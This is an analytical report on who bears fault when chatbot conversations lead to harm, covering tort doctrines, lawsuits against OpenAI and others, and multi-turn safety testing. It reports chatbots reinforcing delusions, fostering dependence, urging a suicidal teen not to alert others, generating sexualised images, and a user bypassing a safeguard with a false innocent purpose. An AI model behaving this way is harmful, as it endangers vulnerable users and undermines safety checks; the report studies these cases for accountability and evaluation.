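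The exception for illness would help a vulnerable user's family only if they could show that the chatbot caused the illness. That is hard to prove, because one can rarely tell from chat logs whether a delusion would have developed anyway. If the user was already ill before the first message, the family would need the exception for a duty to prevent self-harm, or a court willing to consider only whether the death was foreseeable.

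### When the duty was to protect against that very act

Some courts refuse to count the injured person's conduct as fault when the defendant had a duty to prevent self-harm. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient in hospital after a suicide attempt made another attempt there and was seriously injured. She sued members of the medical staff, who argued that she had been negligent herself. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that the jury should not consider this defence, because the staff's duty included preventing her from harming herself. Her actions and capacity were therefore "subsumed within the defendants' scope of duty".

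A hospital watches a suicidal patient because it cannot rely on her to keep herself safe. If it fails to watch her and she harms herself, counting that against her would reduce the hospital's liability because of the very act it was supposed to prevent. The effect would have been greater in *Sauders v. County of Steuben* (1998), an Indiana Supreme Court case about a man who killed himself in jail before his trial. Indiana's comparative fault statute did not apply to the county, so any contributory negligence would have barred the claim completely. The court held that treating the suicide as a bar would eliminate claims for breach of the jailer's duty to protect inmates.

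One New Jersey judge disagreed in a separate opinion in *Cowan v. Doering*, arguing that the jury could have believed the defence psychiatrists and concluded that the patient's act was a calculated gesture, not a genuine suicide attempt. The disagreement was partly about who should decide how much control the patient had. The majority decided this as a matter of law, but the judge wanted to leave it to the jury.

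Other courts have drawn the line elsewhere. *Suicide, Contributory Negligence, and the Idea of Individual Autonomy* (Behnke, 2000) connects this division with how the law regards a mentally ill person's autonomy. Under the Kansas decision in *Maunz v Perales*, jurors may consider a patient's fault unless the health care providers have fully taken over the patient's duty of self-care. A patient who is capable of some care must act reasonably in light of his or her reduced capacity. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2003) took an intermediate view in the case of a psychiatric patient who was injured while trying to leave a hospital. Jurors were to judge her negligence by her own mental state and capacity if the hospital should have foreseen her escape and had a heightened duty of care. In an Illinois case described in *Patients' Responsibility for Their Suicidal Behavior*, the judge let the jury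 consider a dead patient's fault, which would bar recovery if it exceeded 50%, and the doctor won.

A chatbot company has no custody of its users, so it cannot lock a door or send a nurse, and it often does not know who is typing. Under the Kansas approach, it has not taken over anyone's self-care, so the exception would rarely apply in full. The argument for applying it is stronger if the company knows from the messages that a user is in crisis, or if it offers the chatbot as emotional support and promises to respond to signs of danger. The argument is strongest for vulnerable users and very weak for people testing the chatbot, because testers do not need protection from themselves.

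The believer could try to extend the argument by saying that, if a developer has a duty to build a chatbot that does not inflate a sincere user's suspicions, the safeguards were meant to deal with his persistence. Product law offers some support for this. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), a young worker pressed the pedal of a punch press while his hand was under it, and the press had no safety device. The Supreme Court of New Jersey would not let the maker use the worker's carelessness as a defence, because a safety device would have guarded against that carelessness.

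But accepting the argument could eliminate comparative fault for almost any safety feature. Seat belts and door locks also exist because people have accidents, and under *Daly*, jurors can reduce an award when a driver does not use them. One way to reconcile the cases is to ask whether the injured person could reasonably have used the protection. Daly could have fastened his belt, but the worker could not have installed a guard on his employer's machine. The believer cannot retrain the model, so he is more like the worker. If the chatbot had offered him a warning or a break and he had refused it, he would be more like Daly.

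### The European rule

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026, and claims can include medically recognised psychological harm. However, an explanatory recital excludes information itself, such as the content of an e-book. A court would have to decide whether a harmful reply is only information or shows that the software is defective.

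Under Article 13, a court may reduce or cancel the manufacturer's liability if the injured person's own fault helped cause the damage. The article gives no percentages or cut-off. But if a third party helped cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same.

The effect of the man's steering therefore depends on who is hurt. If he falls off the neighbour's step, his fault can reduce his own claim. If the neighbour is injured, the man is a third party, and a developer liable for a defective chatbot owes the neighbour the full amount, though national law may let it recover part of that from the man. Votruba explains that the traditional rule in American states let an injured person collect everything from any one of several wrongdoers, but many states now make each pay only its own share. The European rule affects the tester most. His deliberate jailbreak would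 weigh heavily against any claim of his own, but it would not excuse the developer from liability to someone he harmed, as long as the product was defective.

Courts consider misuse earlier, when deciding whether the product was defective. Article 7 of the directive's final text refers only to "reasonably foreseeable use", although the Commission's original proposal, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), also mentioned misuse. Under the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. That wording helps the fifteen-year-old and probably the believer. It helps the tester less, because a jailbreak may be foreseeable but still unreasonable.

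Article 15 also forbids contract terms that limit a developer's liability towards an injured person, and according to the recitals, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The recitals give negligently failing to install an update as an example of a user's own fault, but chatbot users seldom have updates to install because the company changes the model on its own servers.

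### Entrapment

The criminal defence of entrapment resembles the distinction between steering and disposition more closely than anything in tort law does. In American federal courts, it requires that government agents induced the crime and that the defendant was not already disposed to commit it.

In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met Joseph Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for addiction. The informer repeatedly asked Sherman for drugs, saying he was suffering. Sherman avoided the subject at first but eventually gave in. The US Supreme Court found entrapment and ruled that Sherman's old drug convictions were not enough to show he had been ready to sell. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), agents had written to a man under false names for more than two years before he broke the law. The Court held that prosecutors must prove a defendant was disposed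 to commit the crime before agents approached him.

Since *People v. Barraza* (1979), California's courts have instead asked, regardless of the defendant's character, whether the police conduct was likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to commit the crime.

The federal and California entrapment tests give opposite answers about this conversation if the user is treated as the agent and the model as the suspect. The federal test resembles comparing how the same model responds to different messages. In the invented figures, the man's messages raised the lax model's chance of urging a confrontation from 5% to 60%, which suggests that he led it into the reply. The California test resembles comparing how different models respond to the same messages. The careful model urged a confrontation only 10% of the time after his messages, so a well-behaved model would usually have resisted them,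 and the fault seems to lie with the lax one.

The comparison with entrapment is flawed in several ways. The entrapment defense exists to restrain the state, so someone whose friend talked him into a crime cannot use it. It also leads to a verdict of guilty or not guilty, so it cannot divide fault by percentage. More importantly, being easy to persuade helps a suspect under the federal test, because it suggests that the idea came from the agent, but it is a defect in a product that millions of people talk to. Nobody trained Sherman to give in, whereas a developer trained the model and could have tested how much pressure it would withstand before releasing it.

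Of the three users, the tester is most like an undercover agent, since he knows what answer he is trying to get. The believer applies the same pressure without such a plan. For the vulnerable user, it may be more natural to treat the chatbot as the agent and the user as the person it led on. But if the fifteen-year-old hit the neighbour and was charged with assault, he could not plead entrapment, because the chatbot was not working for the police.

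## How have companies, plaintiffs and courts argued the point?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide that April after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. Adam was a vulnerable user, but OpenAI's lawyers describe some of what he did in terms that would also fit someone testing the chatbot. No jury has heard *Raine v. OpenAI*, so the accounts below are each side's claims.

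### What the Raines allege

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines argue that OpenAI's decisions made it likely that ChatGPT would send replies like the ones Adam received, though they do not claim that anyone at the company chose the words. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

The Raines say Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. The model, GPT-4o, had a memory feature that OpenAI turned on by default and that carried personal details between conversations. The model wrote as if it had feelings, agreed with users and often invited them to keep talking. By March 2025 Adam was spending nearly four hours a day with it. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed these features to make users emotionally dependent.

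They also allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's standing instructions on suicide and self-harm twice.

| From | Instructions, according to the Raines |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | Give users space "to feel heard and understood", stay in the conversation, and do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| 12 February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations" and try to prevent imminent harm; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content |

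The Raines call the 2024 version of the rules contradictory, because ChatGPT had to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. They add that the rules told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. Their account is not entirely consistent, since they also say the rules still required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm and offer crisis resources. Dropping the flat refusal was not necessarily careless, because it can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to.

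The Raines' allegation that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing it is harder to answer. They infer this from new GPT-4o scores that OpenAI published when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% with single questions but 73.5% in conversations of several exchanges, though some of the drop may come from harder questions rather than longer conversations. The Raines also cite press reports that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch one day before a Google event. If they are right, OpenAI released a model designed for long conversations without properly measuring how it behaved in them, and Guo and colleagues' results show how much single-question tests can miss.

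OpenAI's software was meanwhile scoring the chats for risk. The Raines say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. On his last night, Adam sent a photograph of his preparations, and the software scored its self-harm risk at 0%. The flags support the Raines' argument that OpenAI had the information it needed. The 0% score doesn't support that argument, but it does support their claim that the safeguards were poor.

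### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company's lawyers called the death a tragedy but wrote that the full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". They said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he trusted had ignored him when he reached out to them. They also said ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

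Their second argument matters only if the first one fails. According to Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*, the lawyers wrote that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused it or contributed to it, "in whole or in part". That wording could support anything from a complete defence to a small reduction in damages. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, a brief news digest, also lists comparative fault among OpenAI's defences. Another defence is Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide.

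The lawyers based the charge of misuse on OpenAI's terms of use. Under these terms, according to Booth, users may not ask ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and should not rely on its output as their only source of truth. Users under 18 also need a parent's consent, according to Particle.news.

This kind of use was probably foreseeable, because a company has no reason to prohibit something it does not expect. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025), OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who want to hurt themselves towards help. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate came after Adam's death, but the training had begun two years before he died. OpenAI may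 have a better argument that it could not foresee a particular way around its safeguards.

The argument from Adam's history is stronger. The Raines themselves quote him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it harder for them to prove that he would have lived without the chatbot. But people can have suicidal thoughts for years without acting on them, and Adam's history does not rule out the chatbot as another cause of his death.

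The same argument could also hurt OpenAI, because the messages its lawyers cite as evidence that Adam was already at risk also show how much he had told ChatGPT about that risk. The more vulnerable he appears, the harder it is to treat his conduct as ordinary carelessness. In the hospital cases, courts sometimes refused to count such conduct against the patients at all, although those hospitals had custody of their patients and OpenAI did not have custody of Adam.

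Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, called the filing "disturbing". Insurance Journal quotes him complaining that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". His colleague J. Eli Wade-Scott told Tuquero that it was disingenuous to shift liability, because ChatGPT had given Adam instructions and "a last pep talk" on the night he died. In this report's terms, both lawyers argue that Adam's messages were ordinary input and that the model's disposition explains the replies.

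### One transcript, two readings

Both sides cite counts from the chats. The Raines say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam, who mentioned it 213 times. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred him to help 100 times. The Washington Post (2025) counted 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of one method, using account data from the parents' lawyers, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*.

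These counts could all be accurate, since they measure different things, but none shows who was leading the conversation. ChatGPT's replies could be far longer than Adam's messages. Tuquero describes a 384-word reply to a short message from Adam, and whoever writes that much more will use almost any word more often. The Raines say Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, so 100 referrals over several months could still have been rare. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline and then continuing the conversation does not interrupt the harm.

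The exchanges themselves are more informative, though omitting a few words can change what they seem to show. The Raines quote ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and that ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. They introduce this by saying Adam had described himself as close only to ChatGPT and his brother. Tuquero quotes more of Adam's message from transcripts the family provided, in which Adam had written that his brother was "friends with what I show him" and that ChatGPT knew more about him.

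Adam therefore introduced the idea that his brother knew only part of him. ChatGPT repeated it in more polished words, as the neighbour's chatbot did with the man's suspicions. But when Adam said that his brother might be a friend too, ChatGPT answered by presenting itself as the one who truly knew him. The fuller quotation shows that Adam contributed more than the shorter one suggests, though ChatGPT still added this claim about itself.

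In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected to this kind of quotation in general, writing that the original complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The company had given the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public could not check the context. In December 2025 OpenAI added that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

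Another exchange supports OpenAI's objection but is also awkward for the company. In March 2025 Adam asked ChatGPT about methods. Its answer mentioned an innocent purpose it could help with, and said it was there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a more specific question, it resisted at first and gave him crisis resources. He then claimed an innocent purpose, and it answered. The *First Amended Complaint* reduces the chatbot's resistance to five words in brackets but quotes much of the harmful answer.

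OpenAI can describe this as a user deliberately getting around a safeguard. Adam resembles the tester in one message, where he apparently said something untrue to get an answer. The Raines reply that ChatGPT had taught him how to get around the safeguard and already had the history of his suicidal thoughts. Their argument seems stronger, because a one-sentence jailbreak that the chatbot suggested is weak evidence of a skilful user. Adam also lacked the tester's detachment, because he was hiding a danger to himself.

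A later exchange is the hardest to explain by user steering. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where somebody would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it and offered their chat as "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the quotation is accurate, the chatbot was not simply giving him what he had asked for. Earlier messages may still have made that reply more likely, and the full transcript could show how.

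### The coordinated cases in California

Other families and users soon brought similar suits. In November 2025, seven sets of plaintiffs asked for one judge to manage the cases together, which California allows for related cases from different counties. One of these plaintiffs was Allan Brooks, whose delusional spiral Chandra and colleagues cite. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and a bank suing over a killing opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it. His order of 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), joined twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431.

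The order set out how the cases would proceed but did not decide who was at fault. Murphy paused all twelve cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination had argued that the suits concerned the same product and much the same design features, and that OpenAI would probably raise the same defences in each. The model's disposition is common to the suits, so a single judge can hear evidence about GPT-4o's sycophancy once. Someone will still have to read each transcript, because the users' steering will differ from case to case.

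The proceeding has grown quickly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that at a hearing on 24 July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. The litigation could last for years. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December. As of that date, the proceeding had no reported ruling on causation, on whether ChatGPT is a product, or on the fault of any user.

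Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because strict liability applies to products and not to services. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A later National Law Review piece predicts that this description will decide the matter if a court accepts it. That prediction seems too strong, because the Raines also allege negligence, and a company can provide a service negligently.

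The plaintiffs have one helpful precedent from another court. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for her claims because they concerned specific design features. The judge was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling allowed most of the suit to continue, but it did not determine whether the app caused the death, and it does not bind a state judge in California.

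Even if ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs have to show what was wrong with its design. The National Law Review points out that this may be difficult with a language model, since nobody programmed any particular reply. It cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that even developers cannot explain in detail why such a system picks one word over another. The Raines largely avoid this problem by criticising things people did choose, such as the memory feature, the standing instructions and the tests. A plaintiff who could point only to a bad reply would find it harder to show a design defect.

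One of the newer cases depends on who introduced the dangerous ideas. Charbel Habib of Rabieh, Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. According to Focal News, he alleges that Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and that ChatGPT then took on the role of a philosophy mentor and raised existential themes unprompted. If the transcript confirms this, Mathias did very little to steer the conversation at that stage. Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (roughly, a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count does not separate Mathias's words from ChatGPT's, so it cannot show by itself who introduced the theme.

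### When the person hurt was not the user

In August 2025 a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawyers for both estates blame ChatGPT. One allegation, that the chatbot validated Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him, resembles the neighbour example. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court, and its case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. The second suit was filed in federal court about three weeks later on behalf of Emily Lyons and Soelberg's estate.

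The two suits concern the same messages and replies, so the chatbot's causal contribution is the same in both, but Soelberg's conduct plays a different role in each. His mother typed nothing, so OpenAI cannot reduce her estate's damages by pointing to her use of ChatGPT. It would have to argue that her son was responsible for a share of the harm, or that his act cut off its liability entirely. In the suit for his estate, his conduct, including the killing, counts directly against the claim. A jury might therefore find that OpenAI owes a great deal to the mother's estate and little or nothing to the son's. His mental state could, however, count in his favour, as it would for the adult in crisis in the neighbour example.

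OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* because it was similar to the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He found that, although the cases share key facts, "there is doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter" (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). He decided only whether the federal case could go ahead, not whether ChatGPT had caused any harm. His ruling means that two courts could read the same conversation and reach different conclusions about who was at fault.

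In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a federal suit on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. The company relies less on misuse than on the argument that it could not have known what he planned. It also argues that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

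This argument would be much weaker in *Raine*, where Adam repeatedly told ChatGPT what he intended to do. Its strength in the Florida case depends on what the shooter typed. It is stronger if he hid his purpose and asked scattered factual questions, which would have given the model little to respond to, than if he described his anger and his target. Its strength also depends on whether a company "knows" what a user has told its chatbot, even if no employee has read it.

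Tuquero reported in December 2025 that when OpenAI's systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to human reviewers, and the company may notify the police if the risk is imminent. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. If such a system was running in April 2025, the plaintiff could argue that OpenAI was able to learn of a threat and act on it. OpenAI could reply that nothing in the messages would have triggered a review.

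In *Raine*, OpenAI says the use itself was unforeseeable, although it had trained its model for such conversations. In the Florida case, it says it could not have foreseen one person's crime. The second argument is more plausible in principle, because a company can expect some users to be violent without being able to tell which ones.

### The states' suits

State attorneys general have chosen claims that depend much less on any one user. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge in the October suits is deception. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were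 harmful. Their examples of harm include encouraging delusions, helping with violence and giving dangerous medical advice. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

A deception claim concerns what the company told people before they used the chatbot. If OpenAI misled parents about the risks, the claim is no weaker because a teenager later steered the chatbot into a harmful conversation. Steering is still somewhat relevant, because OpenAI could argue that its statements were true of normal use and that the states' worst examples come from abnormal use. The evidence on long conversations would then matter, since long and emotional conversations are a normal way to use a chatbot.

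The states and OpenAI also draw different, though compatible, conclusions from the fact that users can get around the safeguards. According to Bernard and Hendrix, some of the complaints point out that this is easy to do, which the states treat as a reason to doubt the company's assurances. In *Raine*, OpenAI treats it as a breach of its rules by the user.

California's attorney general also sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), published on 17 November. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as public safety. Both the nuisance and deception claims concern the company's conduct across all its users. Neither would help a jury weigh the fault of someone like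 Adam, because neither involves dividing the damages for a single death.

### When the output is itself the wrong

In all these cases, somebody had to act on what the chatbot wrote before anyone was physically hurt. Some outputs do harm as soon as they are generated, so the company can't point to a later decision by the user, only to the prompt.

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI argued, among other things, that users should be responsible for the output because their prompts produce it. The Munich Regional Court rejected this argument in *GEMA v. OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. It held OpenAI, not the users, responsible because the prompts were simple and the company had selected the training data, trained the models and operated them. The judgment was still open to appeal.

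The court's reasoning is close to the distinction between steering and disposition. Asking for a song's lyrics makes them more likely to appear, but a short request doesn't supply the words, which came from the model. The ruling also goes further than the later Munich decision against Google, where nobody had asked for the false statement. In GEMA's case, the company was responsible even though users got exactly what they requested. Because the court stressed how simple the prompts were, the ruling is a weaker guide to cases in which a user pastes in half the lyrics or extracts them over many exchanges.

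xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, faced a similar dispute in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women but in some cases children, to show them in very revealing clothing or undressed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and X's safety account both responded that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

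That is a reasonable position on the users, who knew what they wanted, asked for it and lacked the kind of excuse the believer has. But the comparison with uploading leaves out the company's part. Someone who uploads a picture already has it, whereas Grok made these pictures on request, without long persuasion. A model that produces an illegal image after one plain request is disposed to do so, and the company can discover that by making the request itself.

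Regulators did not accept that punishing users was enough. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. California's attorney general also began investigating xAI. The British and European investigations concerned X's duties to assess and reduce the risks of its service. X would have these duties even if the users who made such pictures were fully to blame. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even if users asked it to.

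## How can a test tell steering from disposition?

One plain request was enough to find the fault in Grok, but testing whether a chatbot would send the man in the neighbour example next door takes thirty messages. Whoever writes those messages is steering the model, so a careless test can measure the tester's influence as much as the model's disposition. Testers get the user's side of a conversation in four main ways: they ask single questions, follow a script, have another model play the user, or take over a real conversation partway through.

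### Single questions and scripts

In a single-question test, every model gets the same message, so a difference between two models' results comes from their dispositions. But the tester has to assume that a dangerous message looks dangerous by itself, and the man's question about what anyone with self-respect would do doesn't look dangerous.

Leading models pass nearly all of these tests. Developers publish the results in system cards alongside new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic reported that the model replied harmlessly to 99.78% of requests that broke its usage policy, and wrote that such tests were "nearing saturation".

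Asking each question once can also miss rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once with the randomness turned off, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. It at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more of them after 1,000 tries per request.

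Researchers can also script a whole conversation instead of asking a single question. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a test with 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, in which a delusion gradually develops. Some scenarios are explicit about the delusion and the harm, and others only imply them. All eight models tested tended to go along with the delusions more than they challenged them. Comparing one model's results on explicit and implicit scenarios gives some idea of the effect of steering, and comparing two models on the same scenario shows how their dispositions differ.

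A tester who scripts the user's messages has to guess what the user would say next. As in a replay, those messages stay the same whatever the model replies, so the test doesn't measure how the model would have influenced the user, for better or worse.

### Simulated users

A simulated user can react to what the model writes. *Spiral-Bench* (Paech, 2025) has Kimi K2, an open language model, play a trusting "seeker" who talks to the model under test. A third model then checks the transcript for protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and for risky behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. The test has 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 for safety in the first results, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

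How much a simulated user steers the conversation depends on its instructions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit, built on Spiral-Bench, in which Kimi K2 played the user. Kimi K2 was told that it could let itself be led into delusional thinking but "should not be the primary instigator". Other instructions increased the steering by telling it to trust the chatbot, latch on to ideas it liked, never end the conversation, and restart it if it stalled. Some of the opening messages also steer a good deal. In one, the user announces "I AM THE AXIS", and in another he asks for help exposing the people who are staging UFO stories.

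Other tests use a simulated user who tries to push the model step by step to a harmful result. For the multi-turn tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's policy experts wrote a persona, its aims and its tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages to match. This user resembles the tester in the neighbour example, while the seeker is closer to the believer, so a good score on one of these tests is little evidence of how the model would do on the other.

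Even two trusting user personas can lead to opposite results for the same model. Hua (2025), in *AI Induced Psychosis*, ran tests similar to Spiral-Bench with different personas and found that Claude 4 Sonnet did well, although it had done poorly on Spiral-Bench. Hua concludes that the model was susceptible to Spiral-Bench's type of persona but not to the others. If so, both scores depend on the persona as well as the model.

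Simulated users also make it harder to separate the user's steering from the model's disposition because, as in the jailbreak studies, each reply changes what the user types next. The difference between two models' results therefore includes their effect on the user. Including that effect is right for predicting harm, but the results don't show how much of the harm would remain if the user had stayed calm.

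### The app and the API

Most testers reach a model through its API, a connection that lets their software send it messages directly. Most of the public uses an app or website, where the company may add standing instructions and filters. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by running 14 opening messages on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the chat website, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

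Two assistants graded each reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject and referring the user to help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| Model and route | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour | Reinforcing delusions (part of the negative total) |
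|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 | 6.59 |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 | 3.57 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 | 1.02 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 | 1.06 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. ChatGPT-5 was slightly worse on the website, though that difference could be due to chance. A tester therefore can't correct an API result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI had described these API models as a way to evaluate what people get on the website, so Kirgis and colleagues had reason to expect similar results from both.

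Anthropic reports that in multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of conversations without the standing instructions of Anthropic's app and in 94% with them. The margins of error were 14 and 7 points, so the improvement is real, though its size is uncertain. A model's disposition includes its standing instructions, so the two figures measure two different dispositions. A company that builds an app on the API without similar instructions gets the weaker one. On single messages about self-harm, the model scored 99.3% even without the instructions, so a test of single messages would hardly have shown the need for them.

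The date of a test also matters. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with Paech's from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages and GPT-5 as the grader. In August, ChatGPT-5's negative behaviour outweighed its positive behaviour about ten to one, but by October the positive outweighed the negative. ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same both times, so a change in the testing procedure probably doesn't explain the difference. The user's instructions hadn't changed either, so the most plausible cause is a change OpenAI made to the model.

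Averages can also hide when in a conversation a model helps. On the website, both models referred the user to help about equally often. ChatGPT-4o did so most in the fourth exchange and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5's pattern is much better for someone whose beliefs are getting worse.

The audit is small, and the grading was rough. The two assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and they barely agreed on harmful advice. Still, the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used. The simulated user was also not always believable. In one conversation it kept typing messages while it was supposedly riding in an ambulance and then arriving at the hospital, and ChatGPT-5 continued as if nothing were odd.

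### Taking over a conversation that has gone wrong

Testers can use real transcripts instead of inventing a user. They give a model the first part of an old conversation, present the earlier replies as its own, and have it write the next reply. The steering then comes from a real person and the older model that wrote the earlier replies. The testers' assumptions still affect the test through their choice of transcripts.

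*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from 18 people's chats in the logs of delusional spirals described earlier. It uses 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, in which the chatbot behaved badly or the user was in danger. For each user message, the model being tested receives the original conversation up to that point and writes one reply. The next test item returns to the original transcript, so the tested model's replies never change what the user wrote.

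In the original chats, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies in these stretches showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same transcripts, the rate was 50.3%. Most of this drop probably doesn't mean the model had improved. The researchers had chosen stretches that went badly, and because replies are partly random, a second try will usually look better. The rerun also lacked any standing instructions and memories of other chats that the original users' chatbots may have had.

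The rerun is therefore the fair comparison for a newer model. GPT-5.4's rate was 15.6%, about 35 points below GPT-4o's on the same text, while a version of Grok 4.20 reached 70%. The user's words and the earlier replies were identical, so these gaps are good evidence that the models differ in disposition.

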